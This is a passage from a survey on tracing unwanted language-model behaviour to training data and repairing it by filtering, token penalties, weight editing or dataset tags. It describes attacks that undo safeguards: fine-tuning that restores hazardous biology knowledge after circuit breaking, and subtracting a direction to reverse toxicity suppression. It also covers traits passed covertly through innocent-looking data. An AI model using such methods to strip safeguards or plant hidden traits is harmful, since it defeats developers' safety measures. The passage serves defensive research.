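In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) extended Chen and colleagues' idea to refusal, a behaviour whose full circuit is unknown. They began with a simple regression that uses 75 sparse autoencoder features to predict how likely Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion weights, is to begin its answer with "I can't". Then, for each of 200 examples, they trained the model for one step on that example alone and calculated how the regression's coefficients would change. A coefficient can change because the features respond differently to the prompts or because the model becomes more or less likely to refuse them.

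Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog, for instance, strengthened the link between refusal and two features, one for violent scenes and one about religious and ethnic groups. It also strengthened the link between compliance and a feature for copyright questions.

These findings are about the regression, which is only a rough substitute for the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression predicted refusal with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have given 68.0%. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was 63.9% accurate and guessing would have given 50%.

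Habibi and colleagues retrained the model without the examples that seemed to affect the wrong features. On 200 test prompts, training on all 200 examples gave 79.5% accuracy. Removing the examples that an automatic rule selected gave 80.0%, and removing those that a human reviewer selected with the method's help gave 84.0%. The largest gain was nine prompts, mainly because the model refused 28 of the 100 harmless prompts instead of 38. The original model had refused only 4 of the harmless prompts, but it also refused fewer of the harmful ones.

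The experiment used a single random seed, and the smaller training sets also had a different balance of harmful and harmless examples. Without a comparison to randomly removing the same number of examples of each type, the gain can't be attributed to the method's choice of examples.

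## Choosing between repairing the data and repairing the model

A developer who has traced an unwanted behaviour can repair the training data and train again, or change the finished model by editing its weights or steering its activations. To address Claude Opus 4.6's language switching, for example, a developer could correct the mismatched translation pairs and repeat the fine-tuning, or suppress the model's representation of the user's native language while the model runs.

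Evidence about the training data helps to predict what a new training run would produce, but it doesn't identify any weights to edit. Evidence about the computation helps to predict what an edit will do to a particular model. The edit changes only that model, so the next one trained on the same data may develop the same fault. Editing usually needs far less computation than retraining, but *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no general way yet to erase data from a trained model.

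### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They searched for this text without influence scores, using a program that flagged every document with at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of their filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the data. They then tested the models on questions about related but less dangerous biology.

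One study compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which repairs the finished model. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them on harmless text. The two methods worked about equally well on ordinary questions but failed under different attacks.

| Attack | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
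|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | Knowledge stays absent | Knowledge soon returns |
| Further training on hazardous biology text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| A passage in the prompt contains the answer | Uses the passage | Resists |
| Further training on biology, plus such a passage | Fails | Fails |

The result with Wikipedia text is the most informative because the model could hardly have learned the missing biology from that text. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights after circuit breaking, whereas the filtered model would have had to learn it.

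The attack on the filtered model used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount in its original training data, so an attacker could easily get enough computing power. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get, because the biology texts they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering may work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. Their explanation fits the experiments on induction heads, which formed even after researchers removed the sequences that contributed most to them.

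### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

Removing whole documents with high influence scores had done little to reduce toxic language, so *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) changed both the influence score and the repair.

The new score applies to single tokens. It starts from the average gradient for a set of toxic responses, g_toxic, and subtracts the average gradient for harmless ones, g_safe:

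score of a token = −(g_toxic − g_safe) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(token)

The subtraction reduces the scores of common words such as "the", which help the model predict both kinds of text. The researchers selected at most 2% of the training tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones. Instead of deleting these tokens, they reversed their effect on training:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens)

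Training on this loss makes the selected tokens less likely in their contexts.

To measure toxicity, the researchers generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and checked whether any was toxic. For a model with 1 billion weights, at least one continuation was toxic on 59.1% of prompts after ordinary training and 6.5% after training with the penalty. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying the method to already pretrained models reduced toxicity by a similar amount, with almost no increase in perplexity. Data provenance can therefore guide the repair of an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

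Removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier lowered the share of prompts only to 35.7%. But this comparison doesn't show how much the influence scores helped, because the researchers deleted the documents the classifier flagged, whereas they penalised the tokens their own method selected. Penalising text chosen by the classifier would separate the effect of how the text was selected from the effect of what was done with it.

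Coalson and colleagues also found that, on prompts where the ordinary model was about to write a toxic word, the penalised model gave such words almost no probability at any layer. They conclude that it had not learned toxic representations. But another of their tests suggests that it had, at least in part, learned to suppress toxicity. They found the direction in the last layer that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. Adding it to the penalised model's activations had no effect, but subtracting it produced toxic text on every prompt. Someone with access to the weights could therefore reverse the suppression.

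### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

Both repairs depend on finding the responsible text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the problem is not visible in the text. For example, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a format filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining data could still acquire the teacher's preference.

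*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) fine-tuned some student models on data from a teacher with a particular trait and others on data from a neutral teacher. The trait passed to the student in all eight new tasks. Comparing the two groups shows that the dataset caused the trait, so counterfactual retraining can identify a dataset as the cause even when a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any example in it.

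The same thing can happen with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed on a trait without any text from the teacher. The student trained only on its own outputs and picked up the trait from the scores a judge model gave those outputs.

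*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that influence scores, an alternative to reading the text, do not reliably filter out subliminal learning. A more promising defence is to record which model produced each example and test that model for unwanted traits. This provenance record shows where the data came from, so it doesn't depend on what they contain.

Subliminal learning may also be less general than these results suggest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect disappeared in its open models when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of a small set of added weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model, whose teacher had a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the standard introduction used in training, which names the model as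 Qwen. Without it, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% of a model with no such training.

For students that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, switching off the added weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. This computational evidence located a fault that could not be found by reading the data, and it suggests a possible repair. It is unclear whether full fine-tuning is always safe, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

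### What deletion does to the remaining data

Deleting the right examples can still have side effects. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on text containing email addresses that each appeared once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it reproduced from the training data, and repeated the fine-tuning. The new model reproduced addresses that the old one had not. After four rounds of deletion, the same prompts yielded no more addresses.

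Because training varies from run to run, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data. The models trained after deletions revealed more distinct addresses than these five did, so chance alone does not explain the result. The original model could already predict the newly exposed addresses relatively easily. The developer would not have learned of them by tracing a leaked address to its source.

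Keeping more personal data does not help, because adding addresses made the existing ones easier to extract. With random sampling, the model trained on the full set revealed up to about seven times as many addresses from the first tenth of the data as a model trained on that tenth alone.

A model may leak an address because of training text that doesn't contain it. Some addresses appeared in the model's output only after it had trained on later text with similar names. When Borkar and colleagues removed the overlapping text from that later stage and trained again, 167 of 177 such addresses no longer leaked. Some of these leaks would have stopped after any change to the data. In a small test with four addresses, training on other randomly chosen text produced the leak in only about 36% of trials. At that rate, roughly 63 of the 177 addresses would still have leaked, but only 10 did, so the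 overlap probably mattered.

### Editing where a fact is stored

A developer who wants to edit a fact in a finished model might first locate it and then change the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this plan in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts a run by adding random noise to the subject of the sentence. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes one perceptron layer.

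The place where tracing found a fact was a poor guide to where edits would work best. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase a fact.

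One reason is that ROME's average success was over 96% at every layer tested except the last. Each layer adds to a running total, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where information about a fact is during a run, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where an edit can alter the answer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found a similar problem with steering. Wang and Veitch used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple steering method made the model's answers more truthful when applied to these heads than to random ones. But when they optimised the change for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. Five of 24 randomly chosen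 heads were each enough on their own. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited component normally produces the behaviour.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities do depend on particular attention heads, and that the model loses the capability when those heads are removed. The findings are compatible, because removing a head tests whether the model needs it, whereas an optimised edit can make the head do something new. Computational provenance is therefore more useful for choosing which component to switch off than for choosing where to write a correction. In either case, the developer has to test the repair with reworded questions and related facts, and train the model a little further to see whether the old behaviour returns.

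### Training a model to name its datasets

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid both retraining and searching for weights to edit. It gives each dataset a tag and trains the model on two versions of every example, one unchanged and one with a special marker at the start and the dataset's tag at the end. When a developer later adds the marker to a prompt, the model gives its answer followed by a tag.

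The researchers also trained the model to refuse when a prompt begins with the marker and the tag of the dataset that covers the question. If a medical dataset turns out to be faulty, for example, the developer can put its tag in front of every prompt. In tests with five datasets, the models refused nearly all questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others.

The tags were right about 96% of the time on test questions, slightly less often than those of a separate, much smaller model trained to recognise the datasets. But a right tag identifies only the dataset a question came from, and the model may have learned the answer elsewhere. On the test of hazardous knowledge, for example, Llama 3 already answered 59% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before the tagged training. The tagged version answered 68% correctly, but attributed all its answers to the tagged dataset.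 To find out how much that dataset contributed, the researchers would have needed to train a model without it.

The refusals don't remove anything from the weights either. If the developer leaves out the tag, the model answers as before. Developers also have to add the tags during training, so the method can't help with an existing model. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.
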